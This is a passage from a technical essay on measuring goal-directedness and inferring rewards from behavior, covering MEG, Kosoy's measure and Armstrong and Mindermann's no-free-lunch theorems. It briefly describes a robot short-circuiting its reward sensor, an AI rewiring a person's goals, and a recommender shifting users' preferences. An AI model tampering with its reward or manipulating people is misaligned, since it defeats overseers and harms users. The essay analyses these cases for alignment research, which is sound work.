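Another commenter compared the count to a misuse of p-values, because the count includes outcomes better than the one that happened. Suppose we know that any optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits in some setting. A result of 10 bits is then evidence against an optimizer, even though random behavior does at least that well only once in 1,024 tries. A complete comparison needs the probability of the behavior under both hypotheses, as in the agent and device mixtures.

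The count also depends on what we expect without any optimization. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) represents this with a default distribution, which describes what happens either if we don't act or if we take some default action. If the ten coins are weighted so that each lands heads 90% of the time, ten heads occur by chance in 35% of cases and score only 1.5 bits.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

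In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott and colleagues apply the same idea to a whole policy instead of one outcome. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is based on how well a system's actions can be predicted by assuming that it is pursuing a given utility function, which scores outcomes as a reward does.

A goal alone doesn't determine how competent the system is. So for each level of expected utility that some policy can reach, MEG uses the policy with the highest entropy among those that reach exactly that level. This prediction assumes the least beyond the goal and the level of competence. MEG is the predictive accuracy of the most accurate policy in this family, minus the accuracy of guessing uniformly at random.

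In environments where the next state depends only on the current state and action, the family consists of soft-optimal policies. With $A$ actions available at every step, the definition becomes

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\lambda}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi_\lambda(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{A}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\lambda$ is the soft-optimal policy for the utility $U$ multiplied by $\lambda$, and the expectation is over the states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$ that occur when the system follows its own policy $\pi$. At $\lambda = 0$ the predicted policy $\pi_\lambda$ is random, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches an optimal one. The best $\lambda$ gives the predicted policy the same expected utility as $\pi$, so a computer can find this $\lambda$ by adjusting it until the two utilities match.

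A mouse sees cheese on its left or right and runs toward it 80% of the time. The utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 otherwise. The best prediction also gives the mouse an 80% chance of running toward the cheese, and its average log-probability is −0.50. Guessing at random gives $\log(1/2) = -0.69$, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, or one bit. This is also its optimization power for hitting one of two equally likely outcomes.

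Fitting $\lambda$ makes the score independent of the utility's scale. For the mouse that always succeeds, a soft-optimal policy with $\lambda$ fixed at 1 gives an average log-probability of −0.13, and doubling the utility raises it to −0.018, although the mouse's goal is the same. With the best $\lambda$, the original and doubled utilities both score 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that the score is never negative, and that it is zero for any utility the system can't affect.

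Since $\lambda$ can be negative, the mouse that always runs away from the cheese again fits the goal of reaching it, with a score of 0.69. The paper defends this by arguing that consistent failure is as unlikely to be an accident as consistent success, and notes that one could give such policies a negative score instead.

### Easy goals and narrow goals

MEG is lower for easy goals because more policies achieve them. Suppose a system always chooses the first of eight doors, and its goal is to choose one of $k$ acceptable doors, including the first. Given only this goal, the best prediction gives each of the $k$ doors equal probability, so the score in bits is $\log_2(8/k)$. Although the system behaves the same way in every case, the score is 3 if one door is acceptable, 1 if four are, and 0 if all eight are.

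Now suppose four doors are acceptable and the system always chooses the first. The true goal scores 1 bit, while the narrower goal "choose the first door" scores 3, because it predicts the choice exactly. If the system instead chose among the four doors at random, the true goal would still score 1 bit and the narrower one less than 0.1. So a narrower goal scores higher when the system always chooses the same one of the options its true goal allows. Rajcic and Søgaard's tennis player, who might want to win or to win by a certain margin, presents the same difficulty.

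MacDermott and colleagues test their measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind pushes it one square further up than intended. The reward is +10 on the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. They enlarge the goal from one square to four and compute an optimal policy for each size.

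Each policy gets two scores. The *known-utility* score uses the actual reward. The *unknown-utility* score is the maximum over a class of utility functions, represented by a small neural network that assigns a utility to each state. Higher numbers in the table indicate a more goal-directed policy.

| Squares in the goal | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
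| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The paper reports that the known-utility score falls as the task gets easier. The score falls by more than half as the number of goal squares increases from one to three, but it rises slightly at four. The unknown-utility score stays high because the optimal policy keeps heading for the nearest goal squares even when others would do, so a utility that rewards only those squares predicts the policy better than the true reward does. With a single goal square, the unknown-utility score should be at least as high as the known-utility score if the network can represent the true reward, but it is lower (34.3, with an error of 2.6). The search can get stuck before it finds the best utility, so its scores are lower bounds.

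In the other experiment, the policy moves at random some of the time. The known-utility score is 2.4 with 10% random moves, 0.5 with 40%, and below 0.01 from 70% on. The unknown-utility score falls from 26.1 to 6.2 and then to about 0.1. Scores should fall as the policy becomes less competent, but the known-utility score's drop from the tens to 2.4 with only 10% random moves is striking. This is probably because a soft-optimal agent makes serious mistakes much less often than minor ones, while these policies make random moves next to the cliff as often as anywhere else. No single $\lambda$ predicts such behavior well. The score therefore depends on the assumed pattern of mistakes as well as on the goal.

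### What the utility may depend on

When the utility is unknown, the score depends heavily on which variables the utility can refer to. If it can refer to the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some utility rewards exactly the actions that policy takes. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the evaluator choose a set of *target variables*, such as the states of a gridworld, that excludes the actions. They mention penalizing complex utilities as an alternative.

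The choice of variables can't solve the problem for a language model scored on the text it writes, because the text is made up of the model's actions. They say that measuring goal-directedness toward this text would not be very insightful. If we treat each completion as one action, the log-probability reward predicts the model exactly, so the score is the logarithm of the number of possible completions minus the entropy of the model's distribution. For 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the first term is 1,561 bits, so a model with an entropy of 2 bits per token would score 1,361 bits. This score measures how predictable the text is and would be about the same for a model with no goals.

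The natural baseline for a tuned model is the reference model rather than random text. The score for the implicit reward is then the KL divergence between the two models. That divergence is about the same for a simple rule and a random lookup table, as the example with a million prompts showed.

Target variables outside the text would be more informative. In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, someone suspects that a content recommendation system is trying to change users' preferences but doesn't know in which direction. With the preferences as the target, the search over utilities would find the direction. If nobody includes preferences among the variables, the score may be low even for a system that strongly pursues such a change. They therefore treat the score as evidence about the chosen variables, so a low score doesn't rule out a goal.

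They also prove that if the system's actions affect the final target only through certain intermediate variables, the score for those variables is at least as high as the score for the target. For example, an agent that is goal-directed toward some outcome next week must also appear goal-directed toward something tomorrow, so an evaluator doesn't have to watch for a week. But the evaluator can't tell from the score whether tomorrow's state is the agent's final goal or only a means to it.

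Calculating the scores requires running other policies in the environment, so a record of past behavior isn't enough. The scores also depend on the situations the system usually encounters, so two almost identical policies can receive very different scores if they take different actions at the start and then spend the rest of their time in different places.

### Sampling policies and rewards at random

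MEG with an unknown utility looks for the one goal that fits best, whereas Xu and Rivera average over many goals. In the simplest version of their comparison, they either draw a policy $\pi$ uniformly from all deterministic policies, or give each reward a random value between −1 and 1 and choose a policy that is optimal for those rewards. The goal-directedness of the policy is the ratio

$$G(\pi) = \frac{P(\pi \mid \text{random reward})}{P(\pi \mid \text{random policy})}$$

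Suppose there are two cells with random rewards, and a robot can stay in its cell or switch to the other. Of its four policies, two go to a particular cell and stay there, and the best policy is the one that goes to the cell with the higher reward. Each of these two has a 1/2 probability of being optimal under random rewards and a 1/4 probability of being picked at random, so its ratio is 2. Always staying put and always switching are optimal only if the rewards are exactly equal, so their ratio is 0.

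A copying reward, which favors whatever actions the policy takes, has little influence on this ratio. If rewards can depend on actions, every policy is optimal for some copying rewards. But when each state offers the same number of actions, these rewards are equally common for every policy, so they don't distinguish one policy from another.

Most random rewards are complicated because they give every state its own number. Sampling only sparse rewards gives more weight to simple goals, because a reward for one state has a shorter description than rewards for all of them.

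The difference is easier to see in a longer corridor. Suppose there are ten cells, the robot can stay or move to a neighboring cell, and each later reward counts half as much as the one before. There are 26,244 policies. Consider the policy that moves right from every cell until it reaches the last one and stays there. With random rewards in all the cells, it is optimal only about once in 24,500 draws, because the robot usually does better by stopping at a good cell nearby. If only one randomly chosen cell has a reward, the policy is optimal about once in 20 draws, when the reward is in the last cell and positive. Compared with the chance of picking this policy at random, these rates are about 1.1 times as high for dense rewards and about 1,300 times as high for sparse ones.

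The letter-counting reward was short to describe without being sparse. Conversely, a reward given only in one randomly chosen state of a huge environment is very sparse, but specifying that state can take many bits. Xu and Rivera suggest that later work could replace sparsity with some notion of compressibility.

There are too many possible rewards to calculate the ratio directly, so they estimate it with a classifier. If half of a set of policies comes from each procedure, and a perfect classifier assigns a policy a probability $p$ of coming from the more goal-directed one, the ratio is $p/(1-p)$. In the random ten-state worlds, the features and classifiers they tried couldn't distinguish policies for sparse rewards from policies for dense ones. When they made the transitions random as well, 10,000 random rewards led to almost as many different optimal policies, and no policy appeared more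 than three times. Making the rewards sparser didn't change this. In such a world, being optimal for some reward distinguishes almost no policy from the rest.

Xu and Rivera trained 50 policies on sparse rewards and 50 on dense ones in the taxi game, and classifiers learned to tell them apart. But when the classifiers were given policies trained on the game's own reward, which is fairly sparse, they labelled them as dense. Xu and Rivera suggest this happened because the taxi can earn the large reward only once, while a policy for random rewards can return to a good state repeatedly. To their surprise, the classifiers rated policies as even denser when these had been altered to stay in one place less often. These results show that the ratio is well defined in a small world, but that a trained classifier may learn something other than goal-directedness.

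The classifier for language models that was trained on the single-token case also identified a model trained with direct preference optimization as sparse, with an accuracy of about 66%. Xu and Rivera call this result tentative.

### Subtracting the length of the goal

Vanessa Kosoy's proposal combines both ideas. Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, considers a policy agentic if it does well by some utility function and that utility function isn't contrived. In the form that Xu and Rivera restate, the measure is

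$$g(\pi) = \sup_{u,\,M} \left( \min_{\pi'} K(\pi') - K(u, M) \right)$$

Here $u$ is a utility function, and $M$ is an idealized computer that determines which environments the agent considers simple and therefore likely. The first term is the length of the shortest policy $\pi'$ that has at least as much expected utility as $\pi$ under $u$ and $M$. The second term is the description length of $u$ and $M$ together. The measure is the largest possible difference between the two terms (a supremum, in case no pair of $u$ and $M$ reaches it exactly).

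Suppose an ambulance drives to the hospital by a shortest route from any of 10,000 junctions in a city. The ambulance chooses without any pattern between routes that are equally short. We treat the map as given, count only programs that choose a turn almost instantly, and ignore the bits needed to describe the expectations. The bit counts in the table are invented, but their relative sizes are plausible.

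| Ascribed goal | Shortest policy that does as well | Length of the goal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep moving | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Make exactly the turns this ambulance makes | 15,000 | 15,000 | 0 |
| Reach the hospital by a shortest route | 12,000 | 50 | 11,950 |

The difference between the two terms selects the hospital. The copying goal does best on the first term because it is the hardest to satisfy, but it takes as many bits to state as the policy itself. "Keep moving" does best on the second because it is the shortest, but it is easy to satisfy.

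The ambulance's policy $\pi$ takes 15,000 bits to describe, and the measure can't exceed that, because $\pi$ is one of the policies over which the minimum is taken. Kosoy suggests reading the measure as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. In the example, about 12,000 bits contribute, and most of the other 3,000 encode arbitrary choices between equally short routes.

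AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized agent, maximizes its expected utility over all computable environments. Its score is infinite because it is uncomputable and no finite program does as well. Xu and Rivera say that random policies have scores near zero, but Kosoy states this as a conjecture. Kosoy also lists variants that use a simplicity-weighted distribution over policies, and asks whether they are essentially the same measure.

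Unlimited computation is a problem for this measure too. If the ambulance's programs can run for as long as they need, a search program can find the shortest route on the map, and the 12,000 bits shrink to the length of the goal plus a few hundred bits of search code. A commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* made the general objection that an explicit optimizer can be a short program, so a policy that optimizes strongly may score low. Kosoy agreed, and said that the version with unlimited computation is only a toy model and that a more realistic one should penalize running time.

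Kosoy also wants to infer which utility a policy pursues, by taking the ones that come closest to the maximum. The copying utility is excluded because its two terms cancel. Kosoy had conjectured that a perfectly agentic policy determines its utility up to certain harmless changes. A commenter pointed out that one can change the utility after an action the policy never takes without making the policy less optimal, and Kosoy accepted that the conjecture was false as stated. Kosoy still disagrees with Armstrong and Mindermann about whether behavior can reveal a utility at all, but concedes that a rock has no canonical one.

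Recent tests on language model agents, such as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), avoid this search by assuming that the agent's goal is the one set by the task. The goal then can't be fitted to the behavior afterward, but a low score could mean either that the agent is incompetent or that it is competently pursuing something else. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) doesn't assume a goal, but every model perfectly fits the utility derived from its own distribution, so a measure built on it would need Kosoy's second term.

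## The no-free-lunch result on recovering rewards from behavior

Each measure so far assumes something about how a system turns a goal into behavior. The agents in the Bayesian comparison take a best action most of the time, and MEG's predicted policies are soft-optimal. Armstrong and Mindermann drop this kind of assumption. They had in mind AI systems that learn what a person values by watching what the person does. People forget things, plan badly and hold false beliefs in systematic ways, so an observer has to infer both the reward and how the person pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behavior alone can't separate the two, and argue that a preference for short descriptions doesn't help. They call this a no-free-lunch result, after older theorems showing that no optimization method beats the others without assumptions about the problem.

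### Planners and rewards

The planner $p$ represents all of a person's rationality and irrationality, and a pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with a policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann keep rewards between −1 and 1 and consider only deterministic policies. They also assume that the observer knows the environment and the complete policy, including what the person would do in situations that never come up, so more observation can't help.

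The robot in the four-cell corridor goes left in cell 1 and bumps into the wall, right in cells 2 and 3, and left in cell 4. One account is that it gets a reward of 1 for each step from cell 3 to cell 4 and plans perfectly, except that it always goes left in cell 1. Another is that it plans perfectly everywhere and also gets 0.5 each time it bumps into the wall in cell 1. Suppose a reward counts 0.9 times as much with each step of delay. From cell 1, bumping into the wall forever is worth 5 and walking over to shuttle between cells 3 and 4 is worth about 4.26, so a perfect planner stays at the wall. From cell 2, shuttling is worth about 4.74 and the wall 4.5, so a perfect planner goes right. Both accounts reproduce the policy exactly, but bumping into the wall is a mistake in the first and part of the goal in the second.

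Armstrong and Mindermann's Theorem 1 generalizes this. For every policy and every reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof takes one line: let the planner return $\pi$ whatever reward it receives. (The theorem's second half is that for every planner, and every policy the planner can produce, some reward makes it produce that policy. This follows from what "can produce" means.)

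The theorem is as trivial as its authors say it is, but it has consequences for anyone who wants to infer a reward with Bayes' rule. The probability of a policy given a reward is

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\, P(p)$$

and this has no value until someone chooses $P(p)$, the prior over planners. Armstrong and Mindermann see here an instance of David Hume's claim that we can't derive what ought to be from what is.

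### The cost of not knowing the reward

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved a theorem that limits how well an agent that can't learn the reward can be sure of doing by acting cautiously. They study agents whose reward signal may be false. In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. If any kind of corruption is possible, the robot can't tell whether the shower is really good and baking cakes bad, or the reverse. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly treat a person's behavior as a corrupted version of the best policy for that person's reward.

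The *regret* of a policy is how much less reward it earns than the best policy. The theorem states that, for any policy the agent follows, there is a reward under which that policy's regret is at least half the largest regret any policy could have under any reward.

The proof pairs each reward with its negative. Let $R$ be the reward with the widest gap between the highest total $M$ and the lowest total $m$ that policies can reach, so $M - m$ is the largest possible regret. A policy that earns $V$ under $R$ earns $-V$ under $-R$. Its regret is $M - V$ under $R$, and $V - m$ under $-R$, where the best possible total is $-m$. The two regrets add up to $M - m$, so at least one of them is $(M - m)/2$ or more.

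Suppose an agent spends ten steps in either of two rooms. One room gives +1 per step and the other −1, but the agent doesn't know which is which. If it stays in one room, its regret is either 0 or 20. If it divides its time equally, its regret is always 10, and no policy has a better worst case. Alex Turner's thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a theorem of the same type, in which alternating between two states loses half the attainable reward whichever state the true reward favors.

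The bound describes only the worst case, so an agent with good reason to think one of the two rewards unlikely can ignore it. But even the most cautious agent can suffer half the maximum regret, and an agent that picks a compatible reward and maximizes it can suffer the full amount, because that reward may have the wrong sign.

### Three degenerate pairs

The usual way around a no-free-lunch theorem is to prefer simple hypotheses. For example, when many curves pass through ten points, we choose a smooth one, and it usually predicts the next point well. Armstrong and Mindermann use three planner-reward pairs, which anyone can build from a policy without understanding it, to show that simplicity helps much less in recovering rewards from behavior.

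The *indifferent planner* $p_\pi$ returns $\pi$ for every reward, and they pair it with the zero reward. The *greedy planner* $p_g$ takes the action with the highest immediate reward. They pair it with $R_\pi$, the trivial reward that gives 1 for the action the policy takes and 0 for any other. For the last pair, they define the negative of a planner by $-p(R) = p(-R)$. The *anti-greedy planner* $-p_g$ then takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and they pair it with $-R_\pi$.

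The corridor robot's policy is small enough to show all three.

| Cell | Robot's move | $R_\pi$ for left, right | $-R_\pi$ for left, right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | 1, 0 | −1, 0 |
| 2 | Right | 0, 1 | 0, −1 |
| 3 | Right | 0, 1 | 0, −1 |
| 4 | Left | 1, 0 | −1, 0 |

The greedy planner picks the higher number in each row of the third column, which gives left, right, right, left. The anti-greedy planner picks the lower number in each row of the last column, which gives the same list. The indifferent planner contains the second column and doesn't use a reward.

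Under these pairs, the robot wants nothing, wants to do exactly what it does, or wants to avoid exactly what it does and fails at every step. None of them refers to shuttling between cells 3 and 4. They also don't distinguish mistakes from correct steps, because the robot never makes a mistake in the first two pairs and loses exactly one point at every step in the third.

The same sign change works on sensible accounts. Suppose $p$ plans perfectly except in cell 1, and $R$ gives 1 point for stepping from cell 3 to cell 4. The negated pair describes a robot that loses a point for that step and plans as badly as possible, except in cell 1. Both pairs produce the same behavior, because $-p(-R) = p(R)$.

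### Why simplicity doesn't exclude them

Consider any pair $(p, R)$ that is compatible with $\pi$, including the one a sensible person would endorse. A program that prints the pair becomes a program for $\pi$ with one more instruction, which applies the planner to the reward. So $\pi$ is never much longer to describe than the pair:

$$K(\pi) \le K(p, R) + a$$

Now start from a program for $\pi$. To get the indifferent planner, add an instruction to ignore the input and run the policy, then attach a zero. To get $R_\pi$, add an instruction to run the policy, compare its action with the action in question, and return 1 or 0. The greedy planner is a short loop that keeps the best action so far. Two minus signs produce the third pair. Each degenerate pair therefore has a description of at most $K(\pi) + b$ bits. Putting the two steps together,

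$$K(\text{degenerate pair}) \le K(p, R) + a + b$$

for every compatible pair, and so also for the shortest one. The degenerate pairs are within a constant of the minimum, however complicated the policy is. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's Proposition 7. The step from the policy to $R_\pi$ is the deterministic counterpart of the conversion from a language model to its log-probability reward.

Their Proposition 8 covers the sign of the reward. Negating both members of a pair takes one short instruction, and doing it twice restores the original. The original and negated pairs therefore always have similar lengths, even though one contains a person's true reward and the other contains its exact opposite.

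Both results need a condition on the language, because someone could design a language to favor a particular pair. Armstrong and Mindermann consider four ways to convert an arbitrary pair, three that produce the degenerate pairs and one that reverses both signs. A language is *c-reasonable* if none of these conversions lengthens a description by more than $c$ bits. It is *reasonable* if it is c-reasonable for a $c$ that they "feel is intuitively low enough".

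The definition comes close to assuming what the propositions conclude. The substantive claim is that ordinary programming languages satisfy it, because applying a function, looping over actions and changing a sign each take a line or so of code. Building more knowledge into the language wouldn't change much. Adding a complete theory of human psychology to an ordinary language could give the sensible pair a very short description, but the four conversions would still take little code, so the degenerate pairs would become short as well. In a c-reasonable language, the sensible pair can be at most $c$ bits shorter than a degenerate one.

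But $c$ bits can be a lot. Under a simplicity prior, a description that is 50 bits longer has about a quadrillion times less weight. If the sensible pair were the shortest and each degenerate pair took 50 more bits, the prior would strongly favor the sensible pair, and Propositions 7 and 8 would both still hold. The sign of the reward is harder to settle this way, because an arbitrary feature of the language decides which version is shorter. If the language's built-in search finds the minimum of a function, as many optimization libraries do, a planner that minimizes is shorter to write than one that maximizes.

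### The unproved step

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that a simplicity prior picks the wrong pair requires the sensible pair to be clearly longer than the degenerate ones. They state this as Conjecture 9 and support it with arguments they describe as mostly qualitative. A proof would need a formal definition of "reasonable", which they note would probably already solve the problem of finding the right reward.

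One of their arguments is that human irrationality takes a lot of information to describe. In experiments by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they were willing to pay for goods. A pair has to imply how strong this *anchoring* bias is in each situation, not just mention it, and so has to imply why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People find it easy to judge whether someone is being irrational, but that doesn't make irrationality simple to describe, since social skills also come easily to people and are notoriously hard to write down as a program.

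Another argument is that dividing behavior into goals and mistakes adds information that the policy does not contain, because people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Joan Miller's finding that Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. They also cite Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, who found that people disagree about the rational choice in the Allais paradox, a betting puzzle, and sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of questions in a survey can affect what people say about their own values. A particular division would therefore carry information about whoever made it.

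Their last argument is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule for inferring preferences from behavior and have not found one. The most explicit attempt, the economic theory of revealed preference, assumes that people choose rationally, so it treats every failure as something the person wanted.

The first of these arguments is weak on its own. A long description of a person's goals and biases is what we would expect if the person's behavior is complicated, and the conjecture compares the pair with the policy. The second argument addresses that comparison, and we can make it more exact. A pair determines a *bias function* $b$, which gives the reward the person loses by acting as they do in each situation. Anyone with the pair can compute both the policy and the bias function, so

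$$K(p, R) \ge K(\pi, b) - \text{a constant}$$

$b$ is trivial for the degenerate pairs but rich for a sensible pair, which is longer than the policy by the number of bits needed to specify $b$ once the policy is known. Conjecture 9 is therefore true if no short program derives a person's biases from their behavior. The failed search that Armstrong and Mindermann mention is some evidence that no such program exists, but not strong evidence, because nobody has ever had a complete human policy to work from.

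The conjecture can't hold for every policy. If a maze robot consists of a map, a one-line reward and a search routine, its shortest description is probably the reward paired with a planner made of the map and search routine. The degenerate pairs would then be a few instructions longer. Whether the conjecture holds for a given system depends on how much the system resembles this robot. People probably don't resemble it much, and trained neural networks have to be examined case by case.

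The same argument applies to the laws of physics, but it matters less there. We can describe everything that happens by initial conditions and laws, or by empty initial conditions and a single "law" that lists the events. The second description is only slightly longer, because the list can be a program that runs the real laws. Hardly anyone gives up on simplicity in physics because of this, and most uses of physics need only predictions, which are the same under both descriptions. When we infer preferences, we need to know how behavior divides into goals and mistakes, because an assistant should help with a person's goals and not with their mistakes.

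As an example of what can go wrong, Armstrong and Mindermann describe an AI system that can rewire a person to pursue a new goal from then on. One planner-reward pair compatible with the person's behavior describes a rational person whose reward after the rewiring is the new goal. Another describes a person whose reward never changed but whose planner stopped serving it. If the system assigns even a small probability to the first description, it may expect to gain by rewiring the person, since it can choose a goal that is very easy to satisfy.

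### Charging for running time

Plain description length ignores computing time, so it does not penalize the greedy pair for wasting it. To choose one action, the greedy planner evaluates $R_\pi$ for every possible action, and each evaluation runs the whole policy. With 50,000 possible actions, the planner runs the policy 50,000 times for each choice.

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider two complexity measures that include running time. Levin's Kt adds the logarithm of the running time, and KT adds the running time itself. Neither measure affects the pair with the indifferent planner, which takes about as long to run as the policy because it ignores the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann can also keep the other two pairs simple by letting the planner read the reward's source code. If the code is a policy wrapped in a comparison, the planner extracts the policy and runs it once.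 They only sketch this proof.

Any planner and reward, run together, already form a program for the policy, with the same total length and running time. A penalty on length and time therefore can't be much larger for the indifferent planner and its reward than for any other pair, so it doesn't rule the indifferent planner out.

This affects the earlier remedy for the simplicity test, in which "win the game" was much shorter than any fast program that plays well. That comparison limits the running time of the program but not of the planner that turns the goal into moves. If the planner must meet the limit too, the goal loses its advantage in length, so the remedy works only if we treat the planner as given.

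Armstrong and Mindermann also reject some simpler fixes. Limiting only the length of the reward still allows the pair with the zero reward, and limiting only the length of the planner still allows the two pairs with greedy or anti-greedy planners. Requiring the two lengths to be similar also fails, because one can divide the situations into two groups, use the indifferent planner in one and the greedy planner in the other, and adjust the groups until the lengths match.

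### Ambiguity that more evidence removes

Researchers knew long before this result that many rewards can fit the same behavior, but most of the familiar cases assume a known planner. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide these cases into two kinds. *Representational* ambiguity exists because adding a constant to all rewards, or multiplying them by a positive number, doesn't change which behavior is optimal. *Experimental* ambiguity exists because one environment doesn't test every preference, and an observer can remove it by watching the agent in other environments. If the observer can choose the environments freely, Amin and Singh's algorithm finds a reward on $d$ states to within an error $\epsilon$, using a number of environments that grows only as $\log(d/\epsilon)$.

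*Reward shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999, is a subtler way to change the reward without changing which policies are optimal. It adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for every move from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function that assigns a number to each state and $\gamma$ is the factor by which later rewards shrink. Along any path the added terms cancel, except for $-\Phi$ of the starting state, so every policy that starts there gains or loses the same amount.

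Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, find every reward that fits a given soft-optimal policy. Let $\beta$ be the weight on entropy and $T(s' \mid s, a)$ the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$. The rewards are

$$f(s,a) = \beta \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

where $v$ can be any function of the state. Each choice of $v$ gives one reward, and $v(s)$ is then the value of being in state $s$, with future rewards included. For a noisy version of the corridor robot, a reward has eight numbers, one for each combination of a cell and a move. The policy fixes four of them, because the two probabilities in each cell add up to 1, and the other four are free. If $v$ is zero everywhere, the reward is $\beta \log \pi$, so the log-probability reward is one member of the family. Cao and colleagues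 point out that many methods of inverse reinforcement learning in effect assume a constant $v$, which amounts to treating the demonstrator as someone who never looks ahead.

Observing behavior under the same reward in a second environment can remove this freedom. In one environment, the observer can't tell whether an action is attractive for its immediate reward or for where it leads. If actions lead somewhere else in the second environment, the future part changes while the immediate part stays the same. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments that differ enough determine the reward up to a constant. A different discount factor can be enough, even if actions lead to the same places. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the method fails when shaping the reward with one function in the first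 environment and another in the second produces the same new reward, which then fits both policies as well as the true one does. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) builds on the same results, starting from the one free number per state that a single expert leaves.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out what many kinds of data leave undetermined about the reward, even when the data is unlimited. They stress that this ambiguity is harmless if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result in the intended use. For example, rewards that differ only by shaping have the same optimal policies.

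This ambiguity can do harm when the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to outcome A or B equally often. A reward of 1 for both outcomes has the same average as a reward of 2 for A and 0 for B, so an observer can't tell them apart from behavior. Once the action always leads to B, the first reward is 1 and the second is 0. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if rewards can depend on where an action leads, the learned reward may have any average value for any action whose effects have changed.

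All these results assume in advance that the planner is optimal or noisy in a specific way. The exact form of the noise can provide much of the information. Skalse and colleagues find that an error-prone judge's comparisons of behavior reveal more about the reward than a perfect judge's, because the error rate indicates how much the two behaviors differ in reward. But this works only if the errors follow the assumed formula, and the researchers caution that human behavior is rarely perfectly optimal or noisy in exactly that way.

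The ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann describe doesn't shrink when we observe behavior in more environments. We can treat a person's behavior in a thousand environments as one large policy, whose situations include which environment the person is in. The indifferent planner returns this policy just as it would a small one, and the negated pair still produces the same behavior as the sensible pair in every environment.

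| Ambiguity | Example | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Scale and constants | Doubling every reward | Nothing, but it doesn't change the optimal policies |
| Immediate versus future reward | Adding a free function $v$ of the state | Watching the same agent under other transition laws or discount factors |
| Unknown planner | Reversing the signs of both planner and reward | Only an assumption about the planner, or evidence beyond behavior |

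### Detecting a goal and identifying it

Of Armstrong and Mindermann's three pairs, the one with the indifferent planner is the device description with an unused zero reward added. The greedy pair is the trivial ascription. The third pair is the trivial ascription with both signs reversed, and any sensible goal can be reversed in the same way.

The simplicity test is useless unless it fixes the planner, for example as soft optimality or the KL tilt. If the planner can vary and we count only the length of the reward, every policy passes, because the zero reward takes a few bits and for any policy there is a planner that produces it from that reward. If we also count the length of the planner, no policy passes by a wide margin, since $K(\pi)$ is never more than $K(p, R) + a$.

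With the planner fixed, the test checks whether any short reward produces the policy, without identifying which reward the system really has. Fixing the planner rules out the indifferent and anti-greedy planners. The log-probability reward is still possible, but its description is as long as the policy's, so the test can exclude it by length. Whether a reward shorter than the policy exists is a definite fact about the policy, given a planner, a language and a limit on computation. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems don't conflict with this, because they concern cases where the planner is unknown.

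I think this reply succeeds for detection, but a fixed planner treats every departure from its own kind of rationality as part of the goal. Suppose a chess program pursues a win but misplays 10,000 particular endgame positions that have nothing in common. Under a rational planner, the reward that reproduces its play has to list those positions, which might take half a million bits. That reward may still be far shorter than the policy, in which case the program passes. A person with hundreds of interacting biases is much less likely to pass, because the reward has to treat each bias as a taste, such as a liking for paying more for chocolate when one's social security number ends in high digits. The test can therefore miss a goal in a system that has one, so a failure is weaker evidence than a pass.

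Even if the reply is right, simplicity can't identify which reward the policy has. If a mouse always runs to the cheese, "get the cheese" is a short reward under a rational planner, and "avoid the cheese" is equally short under a planner that always does the worst thing. The test can show that the mouse's behavior is organized around cheese. To conclude that the mouse wants the cheese, we also have to assume that it isn't perfectly self-defeating, which is easy to accept for a mouse but isn't something we observe.

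### What the KL tilt settles

The problem also applies to a tuned language model, whose implicit reward is unique up to a constant per prompt only because the formula fixes both the planner and $\beta$. In the earlier example with three completions, $\beta$ was 1 and the implicit reward was 1 for the second completion and 0 for the others. The second completion's reward would be 2 with $\beta = 2$ and −1 with $\beta = -1$, and the others would stay at 0. The two models determine only the ratio $r/\beta$, and a negative $\beta$ is the flipped planner, which favors completions with lower rewards. The reward has a definite sign because the formula requires $\beta$ to be positive.

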